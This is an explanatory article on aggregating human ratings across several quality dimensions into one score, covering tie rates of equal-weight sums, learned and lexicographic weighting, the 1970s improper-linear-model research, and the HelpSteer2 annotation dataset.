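# Combining several human quality ratings into one score: equal weights, ties and learned weights

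## Why adding up ratings produces ties and hides what matters

People often rate one thing on several qualities. Conference reviewers score a paper for novelty, impact and clarity, and AI companies pay annotators to score a chatbot's answers for correctness, tone and format. Someone then has to combine the scores into one verdict, because a programme committee can only accept or reject a paper, and a company comparing two answers needs to know which is better. The usual method is to add the scores or average them, which gives the same ranking. Adding is simple, needs no data and often works well. But quite different sets of scores can have the same total, and every quality counts equally, whether or not anyone thinks it should.

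Suppose a reader rates two answers to a factual question from 0 to 4 on correctness, tone and format. Answer A gets 4, 2 and 2, and answer B gets 2, 3 and 3. Most readers would want A, because better tone and format do little for an answer that is half wrong, but both answers total 8, which hides this difference.

### From several scores to one

Each quality is a *dimension*, or *criterion*. The list of scores that one item receives is its *rating vector*, here (4, 2, 2) for A and (2, 3, 3) for B. An *aggregation rule* is any rule that turns rating vectors into one score per item, or into a preference between two items. The plain total or average is the *equal-weight sum*. A *weighted sum* first multiplies each score x by a number w, its weight:

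S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in checklists for grading AI answers, equal weighting is the special case in which each of k criteria has weight 1/k. If correctness has weight 2 and tone and format each have weight 1, A scores 12 and B scores 10. For any choice of weights, A's lead over B is twice the weight of correctness, minus the weights of tone and format, so A wins whenever correctness weighs more than the average of the other two. With equal weights, A and B tie. Changing any one weight slightly breaks the tie, but it is harder to justify which answer should win.

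A *lexicographic rule* uses no weights. It compares items on the most important dimension and goes to the next only if they are equal there, much as a dictionary orders words. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026), a study of rules for ranking applicants, contrasts it with a scoring rule, which permits numerical trade-offs across criteria. With correctness first, A beats B without any comparison of tone or format. The same rule also prefers (3, 0, 0) to (2, 4, 4), which fewer readers would accept. On this scale, a weighted sum with steep weights of 25, 5 and 1 gives the same order, because the largest possible lead on the two lower dimensions is worth 24, which is less than one point of correctness.

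*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks AI responses by hard rules first and uses the average score on softer principles only to break ties. The hard rules tied in 41–42% of pairs. In those pairs, the average matched the benchmark's preference 58–59% of the time, slightly better than chance.

People can state an *importance hierarchy*, an order of the dimensions from most to least important, or a researcher can infer one from their choices. In *learned aggregation*, a researcher collects overall judgments alongside the separate ratings, then fits weights, or a more flexible function, to predict the judgments from the ratings. In AI work, the overall judgment is usually a *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to one prompt (the text a user sends to the system) and a label marking the better one. Developers use these pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores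 each response as a stand-in for human judgment.

Ratings can also be converted into pairwise preferences. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a conversion in which the response with the higher total is preferred and equal totals make a tie. The conversion can't be reversed, because a preference label doesn't show which criteria the winner met.

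Most fitting of this kind rests on the *Bradley–Terry model*. In its original form each item has a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strength is the exponential of a score S, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(A) − S(B)))

so that only the difference between the scores matters. *Beyond Pixels* (2025), which rates images on four dimensions of visual aesthetics, puts a weighted sum in the place of S and picks the weights that make the human labels most probable. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, answer A scores 3.0, answer B scores 2.5, and the model gives A a 62% chance of winning. With equal weights the difference is zero and the chance is exactly 50%. Doubling all the weights leaves the order alone but raises A's chance to 73%, so fitted weights carry information about how decisive people are as well as about what they value.

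### How often totals tie

Ties of this sort are fairly common. Suppose every dimension has the values 0 to 4 equally often and all scores are independent. With one dimension, two items match one time in five. With two dimensions, there are 25 possible pairs of scores. One pair totals 0, two total 1, and so on up to five that total 4, then back down to one that totals 8. The chance that two items have equal totals is the sum of the squared chances of each total, (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) / 625, or 13.6%. The same calculation gives 11.2% for three dimensions and 9.8% for four.

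A short formula comes close to all of these. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores on one dimension, in steps of the scale, and k the number of dimensions. The difference between two independent totals then has variance 2kσ². If its distribution is roughly a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that it equals exactly zero is the height of the curve at the centre:

chance of a tie ≈ 1 / (2σ√(πk))

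When five rating levels are equally common, σ is √2, and the formula gives a tie rate of 11.5% for three dimensions, close to the true 11.2%. Adding dimensions reduces ties slowly. The tie rate is inversely proportional to √k, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

Bunched ratings produce far more ties, and raters rarely use the whole scale. If they give a 3 half the time and split the rest evenly between 2 and 4, σ drops to 0.71 and the tie rate with three dimensions doubles to 22.6%. Yes/no criteria are an extreme case. With five of them, each met 80% of the time, σ is only 0.4 and about 32% of pairs have equal totals.

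| Independent scores | Equal totals | Different vectors | Same vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension, levels 0–4 equally common | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 dimensions, same levels | 13.6% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| 3 dimensions, same levels | 11.2% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 dimensions, same levels | 9.8% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 dimensions, scores bunched around 3 | 22.6% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| 5 yes/no criteria, each met half of the time | 24.6% | 21.5% | 3.1% |
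| 5 yes/no criteria, each met 80% of the time | 32.0% | 17.4% | 14.5% |

Real ratings are not independent, because some qualities trade off against each other. For example, a fuller answer is usually less concise. A high score on one dimension then tends to come with a low score on another, so the totals vary less and ties become more common. With three dimensions and an average correlation of −0.25 between them, the variance of the total halves and the formula gives about 16% ties instead of 11.5%. If every gain on one quality came with an equal combined loss on the others, all totals would be equal.

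If raters who like an answer score it higher on every scale, the scores are positively correlated and the totals spread out. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the tie rate to about 8%. The formula stops working near perfect correlation. If all three scores always move together, the totals change in steps of three and the tie rate returns to 20%.

Similar items also tie more often than the table suggests, because the calculation compares two items drawn at random, while in practice people often compare two good papers or two answers from the same model. If the two totals have a correlation of 0.75, the tie rate roughly doubles. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models, show a similar pattern, although voters there declare ties directly instead of giving ratings that are added up. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate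 of 21.1% between models whose decisive votes split almost evenly, and the tie rate tended to fall as the winner's margin grew (correlation −0.575).

Peer reviewers often give different papers the same score on a criterion. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that over 30% of pairs of papers scored by the same reviewer were tied on any given criterion. The share was even higher among the top papers.

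Ties cause different problems in evaluation and in training. Yang and colleagues measure a scoring rule by how often it picks the response that people preferred, and they give half credit for a tie, so a rule that ties 32% of the time cannot exceed 84% accuracy, even if all its other choices are correct. In reinforcement learning, one common method, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers have the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question.

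### Ties that weights can break and ties they cannot

The last two columns of the table separate two kinds of tie that need different remedies. A *cancellation tie* is a pair of different rating vectors with the same total, like A and B. An *identical-vector tie* is a pair with the same rating on every dimension. Reweighting can break only cancellation ties. Any rule that uses only the ratings, whether a weighted sum, a lexicographic order or a large neural network, gives the same output for identical vectors.

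This limit hardly matters with three dimensions on a five-level scale, where items with identical ratings account for 0.8 of the 11.2 points. With five easy yes/no criteria, they account for 14.5 of the 32 points, nearly half of all ties, because so many items pass every criterion or fail only one. Breaking these ties requires finer scales, another criterion, or a second look at the items, since changing the weights can't separate identical ratings.

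Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, built 4,200 answer pairs with known results on five yes/no criteria, such as correctness and concision. In 2,566 pairs, one answer *dominates*, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so any positive weights would pick it. In another 289, the two answers have the same result on every criterion. In the remaining 1,345, each answer is better on at least one criterion, and in 518 of those each wins the same number. Equal weights therefore leave 807 pairs tied, about 19%, and changing the weights could settle at most 518 of them. Because the pairs were constructed, these shares don't show how common ties are elsewhere. For HUMAINE, a collection of human votes on pairs of AI models, the paper's figures imply that the equal-weight total over four criteria was zero, a tie, in about 12% of 30,425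 comparisons.

When positive and negative ratings cancel out, answers that differ in important ways can tie. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scores medical answers on each criterion as +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. The profiles (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, 0, 0) both average one third, although the first answer contains a medical error and the second only omits content.

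They break ties with a separate AI judge instead of new weights. When all eight sampled answers to a question have exactly equal rewards, the judge compares them in pairs, in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same in both orders. The judge rereads the answers and may consider clear errors that no criterion covers, so it can also break ties between answers with identical ratings on every criterion. With this step, the score on HealthBench-Hard, a test of medical answers, rose from 36.4 to 39.0, but the average over six medical tests rose only from 51.5 to 51.8, and each variant was trained only once.

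Other researchers keep the ratings but change how they combine them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from educational testing that gives each criterion its own difficulty and estimates a single underlying quality from the pattern of passes and failures. When two answers passed the same number of criteria, one version of the model gave them different scores in 83.3% of pairs on medical questions and 39.3% on science questions. Pairs with identical verdicts on every criterion necessarily stayed tied. Breaking a tie doesn't guarantee that the better answer scores higher, and the training gains were more modest. Compared with training on the points total, the full method raised by 1.7 percentage points the share of criteria that a small model satisfied.

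Simple unequal weights reduce the number of cancellation ties but don't eliminate them. If correctness counts double in the three-dimension case, the tie rate falls from 11.2% to 7.8%, but new ties replace some of the old ones. For example, A, with ratings (4, 2, 2), now ties with (3, 3, 3) at 12 points.

A hybrid rule weights the attributes equally and uses their order of importance only to break ties. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *Regions of rationality*, noted that equal weighting of yes/no attributes often produces ties, and tested such hybrids in simulated choices. The hybrids generally chose the best option more often than equal weighting with random tie-breaks, but when the attributes overlapped heavily the gain was small and sometimes reversed. In *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives*, a rule that eliminates options attribute by attribute, in order of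 importance, worked well in a wide range of conditions, but equal weighting with that rule as a tie-break did better when the chooser was quite willing to trade one attribute for another.

Ties can also help in learning weights. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair affects the fit only through the difference between its two vectors, which is (2, −1, −1) for A and B. If people choose A, the fit shifts weight towards correctness and away from tone and format. A pair of identical vectors has a difference of zero, so it doesn't change the weights, whatever the label. A researcher who discards cancellation ties on which people do have a preference therefore loses direct evidence that the weights are unequal.

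### What an equal-weight sum takes for granted

Adding up ratings without explicit weights means assuming, first, that all dimensions matter equally. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining national statistics into country rankings, notes that equal weighting still assigns weights, and that this choice can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for them.

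Pan and colleagues treat the relative importance of criteria as a premise someone must add, since a list of criteria does not imply it. In their example, answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost, while answer B picks one option and stays within twelve words. With equal weights, the answers tie. Weights of 0.35 on each of A's two strengths and 0.15 on each of B's give A the win by 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights gives B the win by the same margin.

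Language models can also favor the answer that wins more criteria even when told not to count them. Pan and colleagues gave six models, with step-by-step reasoning off, the exact verdicts on each criterion and told them not to count criteria and to withhold judgment when the criteria conflicted. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the two answers swapped positions, that answer had won more criteria.

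Equal weights do more harm when the criteria are more evenly split between the two models. In HUMAINE, each voter also named an overall winner. Where one model dominated, the overall vote went against it in 0.9% of the decided cases. Where three criteria favoured one model and the fourth favoured the other, the equal-weight verdict was wrong 3.9% of the time. Where two criteria favoured one model, one favoured the other and the fourth was tied, it was wrong 13% of the time, calculated from the published counts. Over all the pairs it could decide, the equal-weight sum disagreed with the voters less than 2% of the time, which is a good record, but its errors are concentrated in the cases where different weights could change the result.

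The second assumption is that the scales are comparable, so that a point of tone is worth as much as a point of correctness, and the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. Even when every dimension uses the same 0–4 scale, a dimension where nearly all ratings are 3 hardly affects the ranking. Its effective weight, meaning its actual influence on the ranking, is therefore smaller than its nominal weight.

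A sum with positive weights is also a *monotone function*, meaning that its output never falls when an input rises. This suits correctness, where more is always better, but not length or formality, where the best value lies somewhere in the middle. No choice of weights can fix this problem.

Double counting is easy to miss because it arises when the criteria are chosen, before any ratings are added. If two dimensions measure the same property, that property gets the sum of their weights. Yang and colleagues describe an answer that makes one recommendation, satisfies three overlapping criteria with it, and so outscores an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer opening hours. Correlation alone does not prove duplication. The OECD discusses two indicators of business technology, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation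 of 0.88. It leaves open whether they measure one thing twice or two different things that happen to occur together.

The last assumption is compensation, meaning that a gain on one quality makes up for an equal loss on another, at any level. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an answer that names the wrong capital of France outscores one that says Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Unequal weights change how much of one quality is needed to offset another, but they still allow the offset, which is why the OECD describes weights in a sum as trade-offs and not as measures of importance. If correctness has a weight of 2 and the other two qualities have weights of 1, a two-point gain in tone offsets a one-point loss in correctness, however low correctness already is.

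The OECD suggests the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, for anyone who wants high scores to compensate less for low ones. It penalises a low score on any criterion, so it limits compensation without putting correctness first. In the opening example it gives A about 2.52 and B about 2.62, which breaks the tie in favour of B, the half-wrong answer, because its scores are more even.

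### Combining raters is a different problem

When several people rate the same item, their scores form a table with a row for each person and a column for each dimension, such as correctness or tone. Averaging down a column combines raters, while adding along a row combines dimensions. Averaging over raters makes exact ties rarer because it produces fractions, but it doesn't determine how much correctness should count relative to tone.

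Raban (2024), in *How should we aggregate ratings?*, considers two users of a film website, one who mostly gives scores from 3 to 7 and one who gives only 9s and 10s, in equal numbers. A 9 is high praise from the first user but puts a film in the bottom half of the second user's ratings. Raban proves that when people use personal scales like these and also disagree about which films are better, the plain average need not converge on the films' quality, however many raters there are. Raban's proposed correction first converts everyone's scores to a common scale, and it reduces to the plain average when all raters rank the films alike.

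The order of the two steps can matter as well. In MultiPref, a dataset in which four evaluators compare the same two AI responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, each evaluator also gives an overall preference. Pan and colleagues predicted that preference from the separate judgments wherever one response dominated. The prediction was wrong in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%) when it used the evaluator's own judgments, and in 780 (28.8%) when it used the average of the other three evaluators' judgments. The gap was about the same size when they used a single other evaluator instead of the average, so averaging did not cause it. People who disagreed about the overall winner had mostly disagreed about the separate qualities already. Weights fitted to averaged ratings and one person's overall choice would reflect some of that disagreement, which would then look like a view about what matters.

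## Equal weights against fitted weights in the prediction research of the 1970s

Weights fitted to data reflect chance error as well as how much each score matters. In the 1970s, psychologists found that this error was often large enough to cancel the benefit of fitting, so adding up standardised scores predicted new cases about as well as regression weights did, and sometimes better. This remains the main argument for equal weights, but it depends on conditions that quality ratings do not always meet.

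### Judges, formulas and simple addition

The research grew out of comparisons between experts and formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about patients with statistical predictions. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that the formulas were at least as accurate as the clinicians in every study. A typical formula was a weighted sum, with weights chosen by multiple regression to fit a known outcome as closely as possible.

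Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a sum with optimal weights a *proper linear model*. In an *improper linear model*, the weights are set some other way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing what to look at and rating it, but bad at combining the ratings. In one study, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall rating had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' feature ratings predicted survival.

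Dawes's own data came from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the psychology faculty rated 111 students from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes predicted these ratings from undergraduate grades, the selectivity of the student's college, and the score on the GRE, a standard test for graduate applicants. Regression weights fitted on half of the students gave a correlation of 0.38 on new cases, while equal weights gave 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty ratings, although only 23 of the students had comparable committee ratings.

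Researchers at the University of Illinois had ten measures on each of 90 first-year psychology students, including aptitude tests, college grades and peer ratings. They asked 80 other students to predict the first-year grades. In a third dataset, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to predict whether each of 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. In the last dataset, people in a laboratory task learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compiled these results in 1974. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome.

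| Method | Oregon faculty ratings | Illinois grades | Psychiatric diagnosis | Ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, average | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Weights inferred from the judges | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Random positive weights, average | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Regression, tested on new cases | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.46 | not given |
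| Best possible weights for the same data | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat regression in two datasets and lost clearly in one. The dataset where they lost had 78 patients per predictor, compared with nine students per predictor in Illinois. Dawes had already attributed the success of equal weights in 1972 to having too few cases per variable for stable regression weights. The Oregon result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each half of the sample had only about 55 students, and chance can easily move a correlation by 0.1 in a group of that size. The ellipses could hardly have favoured unequal weights, since the experimenters' formula treated the three dimensions alike.

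For each dataset, a research assistant built 10,000 weighted sums with random weights, fixing only the direction of each weight so that a higher score always counted in favour of the predicted outcome. On average, these sums predicted about as well as weights inferred from the judges. Equal weights did better than the average random set in every dataset, and Dawes shows that they must. The equal-weight total is in effect the average of many random totals, and averaging cancels part of the error specific to each.

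Inferring weights from a judge's overall predictions is an early form of learned aggregation. Dawes found that these weights usually predicted better than the judge they came from, because a formula applies the same weights to every case while a person gets tired or distracted. They still did worse than equal weights in all four datasets. But the predictions were tested against an outside event, such as a diagnosis or a year's grades. When the aim is to reproduce people's overall preferences, the outcome to predict is the judge's own verdict, and the table doesn't show which weights would predict that best.

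"Equal weights" in these studies also means that the researchers standardised every predictor to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before adding them up. Dawes compares an applicant with a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. If someone added the raw numbers, the 70-point difference on the test would far outweigh the 0.4-point difference in grades. Quality ratings usually share a scale, so the problem is less obvious, but a plain total of them is not quite the rule that did well in these studies unless their spreads also match.

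The predictors must also be scored so that higher values go with a higher expected outcome. According to Dawes, a weighted sum works well when the expected outcome is a monotone function of the predictors, even a curved one. Later tests on reviews of papers and hotels include overall judgments that a weighted sum fits badly, whether the weights are equal or fitted.

### Why different weights can give nearly the same total

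Equal weights cannot lose much if the equal-weight total and the best weighted total rank the items almost alike. How similar they are depends on the weights and on the correlations between the dimensions. Suppose there are k standardised dimensions and every pair of them has the same correlation r. The variance of the equal-weight total is then k(1 + (k−1)r), the variance of the weighted total is (1−r)Σw² + r(Σw)², and their covariance is Σw·(1 + (k−1)r). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

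correlation between the totals = Σw·√(1+(k−1)r) / √(k[(1−r)Σw² + r(Σw)²])

If correctness has a weight of 3 and tone and format have weights of 1 each, the three weights sum to 5 and their squares sum to 11. If the totals also follow a bell curve, the correlation between the two rules' totals determines how often the rules put a random pair of items in opposite orders.

| Correlation between dimensions | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs in opposite order |
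|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.87 | 16% |
| −0.4 | 0.56 | 31% |

With positive correlations, an item that is good in one respect tends to be good in the others, so a total with any positive weights mostly measures this general quality. Negative correlations reduce the variance of the equal-weight total much more than that of the weighted total. As r goes from 0 to −0.4, the equal-weight variance falls from 3 to 0.6, while the weighted variance falls only from 11 to 5.4. At r = −0.5, every item would have the same equal-weight total, and the ranking would depend entirely on the weights.

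Weights matter most when items that score higher on one quality score lower on another, which is also when totals tie most often. A shortlist can create this pattern even if the full set of items doesn't have it. When a committee keeps only items with high totals, an item with a low score on one quality needs high scores on others to get in, which lowers the correlations between qualities among the shortlisted items.

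Researchers of the time tended to treat these correlations as signs of close agreement. Dawes cites a 1938 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks and gives the example of two uncorrelated predictors X and Y, for which X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. He offers this as evidence that the exact weights make little difference. But at a correlation of 0.80, the two formulas rank about one random pair in five in opposite orders, which is a lot if the task is to say which of two answers is better.

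The two totals disagree about the order of close pairs much more often than they do for the average pair. Suppose the totals have a correlation of 0.96, and two items differ on the equal-weight total by only a tenth of the standard deviation of such differences. The weighted total then reverses their order about 36% of the time. If the equal-weight totals tie exactly, they can't be used to predict which item the weighted total will favor. The high overall correlation comes mainly from pairs that are far apart, whose order people seldom dispute.

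### Wainer's theorem and its corrections

Wainer (1976) made the boldest case for equal weights in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, arguing that they lose little accuracy even when the true weights are known. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had earlier recommended equal weights, partly because they need no estimation and outliers cannot distort them, except in samples large enough to show that the true weights differ.

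If one standardised predictor has the correct weight β and someone uses the weight a instead, the prediction loses (β − a)² of the outcome's variance. An error of 0.1 therefore loses only 1% of the variance. Because the loss is a square, it grows slowly near the best weights, a property that Dawes calls a flat maximum. With k uncorrelated predictors, the total loss is the sum of the individual losses. Wainer supposed that the true weights were spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replaced them all with 0.5, and concluded that the expected loss was less than k/96.

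The correct expected loss is k/48, twice Wainer's figure. Wainer integrated the squared error over the interval but did not divide by the interval's width of one half to get an average. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, cites a correction that James Laughlin published in 1978 and adds a more damaging objection. Uncorrelated predictors with weights that average 0.5 each explain, on average, at least a quarter of the outcome's variance. Four of them with unequal weights would explain more than 100% of the variance, so the theorem's conditions can hold for at most three predictors. With three predictors, the corrected loss is about 6% of the outcome's variance.

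Wainer also wrote that any interval of width 0.5 gives the same result. The absolute loss is the same, but it is a larger share of the explained variance when the best weights explain less. Equal weighting loses about 8% of the variance that the best weights would explain if the true weights run from 0.25 to 0.75, and a quarter if they run from 0 to 0.5.

Rozeboom therefore measures the loss by the squared correlation between the two totals. For uncorrelated dimensions with equal variances, this is 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The weights 3, 1 and 1 have v² = 0.32, which gives a squared correlation of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.87, as in the table above.

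Rozeboom also shows that a reasonable average correlation between dimensions does not guarantee that weighted and equal-weight totals agree, because it matters which dimensions have the large weights. For example, suppose accuracy and completeness form one group and tone and format another, with correlations of 0.8 inside each group and none between the groups. If accuracy and tone have weights of 3 and the other two have weights of 1, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.99 with the equal-weight total, because each heavily weighted dimension is closely correlated with a lightly weighted one. If accuracy and completeness have the weights of 3 instead, the weights favour one kind of quality over another. The correlation then falls to 0.89, and the share of reversed pairs rises from about 5% to 15%. The average correlation between dimensions is 0.27 in both cases, and the formula that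 assumes a common r would give 0.95 for both.

The corrections weaken Wainer's theorem more than his practical advice. He recommends orienting every predictor so that higher values predict higher outcomes, discarding those whose direction is unclear, standardising the rest and adding them up. He also suggests running a regression to find predictors with very small or negative weights, so even this method may require some outcome data.

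### How many cases fitted weights need

Regression weights always fit the sample they were estimated from at least as well as equal weights do, because equal weights are one of the possible solutions. Part of that fit is to accidents of the sample (*overfitting*) and disappears on new cases. Equal weights don't depend on the sample, so they can't overfit, but they have a fixed error because they differ from the best weights.

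Advice on when to switch from equal weights to regression weights has varied widely. Dawes put the threshold at 15 to 20 cases per predictor. *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (Ayres, 2020) reports from other simulations that Schmidt found no advantage for regression below 200 cases in total, while Dorans and Drasgow found that it caught up with equal weights at 120. Claudy found that equal weights did better in 16 of 18 simulated populations when there were only 20 cases.

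Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew samples from large real and synthetic datasets, derived weights from each sample and tested them on the full dataset. They advised against regression weights unless prediction error is extremely small or there are more than 100 cases per predictor, as quoted in *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), a post on the statistics blog Minimally Sufficient. The post's author accepts that simple weights can predict better when data are few and noisy, but objects to a blanket rule because someone with more data should be able to learn from it. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partly repeated the simulations with values meant to be realistic for social science and concluded nearly the opposite, that researchers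 should keep using ordinary regression except in the rare case where they already know a lot about how the variables are related.

These thresholds disagree partly because no single number of cases per predictor can be right. Davis-Stober (2011), in *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares*, works out which true weights favour a fixed scheme, given the sample size, the error variance and how predictable the outcome is. A rough version of the calculation is possible by hand. Let R be the correlation between the best weighted total and the outcome, and let ρ be the correlation between the equal-weight total and that best total. Equal weights then predict the outcome with a correlation of Rρ. Fitted weights reach the same accuracy on new cases at a sample size of roughly

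n ≈ (k−1) · (1−R²)/R² · ρ²/(1−ρ²)

For the weights 3, 1 and 1, with R = 0.5, the break-even point is about 20 cases if the dimensions are uncorrelated and 75 if their correlations are 0.5. With the same correlations of 0.5 but R = 0.3, it rises to about 250. The break-even point for the same true weights can therefore range from about 7 to more than 80 cases per dimension. The formula's estimates are somewhat too low for very small samples, but they fit the psychiatric data well. With R = 0.46 and ρ about 0.74 in those data, the break-even point was around 45 patients, and the regression was fitted on hundreds.

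In Ayres's own simulations, regression improved relative to equal weights as the predictors became more correlated with each other. This seems to contradict the correlation formula, in which positive correlations make weights matter less, but the formula holds the weights fixed, while Ayres fixes each predictor's correlation with the outcome. Suppose two predictors have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with the outcome. If they are uncorrelated with each other, their best weights are 0.5 and 0.3. If their correlation is 0.5, the weaker one mostly repeats the same information as the stronger one, and the best weights become 0.47 and 0.07. Equal weights then reach 92% of the best possible correlation with the outcome instead of 97%. A strong correlation between two dimensions therefore doesn't guarantee that equal weights are harmless, since one of them may need almost no weight.

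With five dimensions and thousands of overall judgments, chance error in the fitted weights is usually tiny, so overfitting is not much of a reason to prefer equal weights. Fitting may still gain little, because equal and fitted weights can give very similar totals. How similar the totals are depends on the dimensions and the items, so collecting more judgments won't change it.

### Choosing weights without an outcome

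Fitting weights by regression requires outcome data, and sometimes nobody can measure the outcome. Dawes gives the example of selecting doctoral students for their eventual professional fulfilment, which couldn't be assessed until at least 20 years after the doctorate. Equal weights are attractive in such cases because they need no outcome data, but without those data nobody can check how much accuracy they lose.

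Dawes's main example is a dispute over police ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they expected to stop an attacker more effectively. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that the new bullets would cause far worse injuries. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated what a bullet should do from what each bullet does. Policymakers named three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The bullet chosen this way had greater stopping effectiveness and a lower risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

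Dawes presents this as a success for knowing what to look at and then adding. But the new bullet was better than the old one on every dimension, so the improvement did not depend on the weights. The weights mattered for the choice among the eight bullets that no other bullet matched or beat on both stopping effectiveness and harm. Among those eight, more stopping effectiveness always came with more harm, so equal weighting was a decision about how much harm to accept. The experts' ratings of serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so if both went into the sum separately, harm had about two thirds of the weight rather than half.

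## HelpSteer2: human ratings on five qualities

The effect of the weights depends on how much the ratings on each quality vary and how strongly they correlate. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA published these figures for a dataset they collected, with two AI responses to each of 10,681 prompts. Annotators scored every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To train reward models, the researchers had to combine the five scores into one. They first used weights found by search, but a few months later they got a slightly better result from the helpfulness score alone.

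### What the annotators rated

The five qualities came from an earlier dataset, *HELPSTEER*, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) created to record what makes an answer helpful, because a model trained only on overall preferences can learn to reward length instead. About 200 annotators rated its 37,120 responses, one annotator per response. For HelpSteer2, the team hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and at least three of them rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it.

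The team then kept the three annotations that agreed best, and removed the roughly 10% of samples where the helpfulness scores were still more than two points apart. Over the whole project, the team and Scale AI threw out about half of all annotations. Agreement in the table is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

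| Dimension | Agreement | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Same correlation in 2023 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.943 | 0.853 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.498 | 0.635 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.181 | 0.236 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.060 | 0.256 |

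Agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465 at first. Clearer guidelines, quality checks and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706. The final filter removed disagreements, so it necessarily raised agreement again. Agreement on coherence stayed low, probably because most answers score close to 4, which leaves few real differences to agree on. An equal-weight sum would give the noisy coherence score the same weight as correctness.

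### What a plain total would reward

Adding the five ratings with equal weights can give a less helpful answer a higher score, as an example in the rating guidelines shows. The prompt contains a paragraph about a song and a yes-or-no question about whether it includes any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2, in the same order. Its total is higher, 14 against 12, because it is longer and its language is less basic.

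Complexity and verbosity describe an answer's style, and neither a high nor a low score is better in itself. Under the guidelines, a particularly long answer gets 4 for verbosity, whether its length comes from repetition or useful detail. The team trained a model to write answers with requested scores and got better answers by requesting 2 on both scales than by requesting 4.

The drop in verbosity's correlation with helpfulness, from 0.256 to 0.060, fits this result. Responses averaged about 500 characters in the 2023 data and about 1,500 in HelpSteer2. Extra length helps short answers but stops helping once they are long enough. Wang and colleagues instead read the drop as a sign that length influenced the annotators less.

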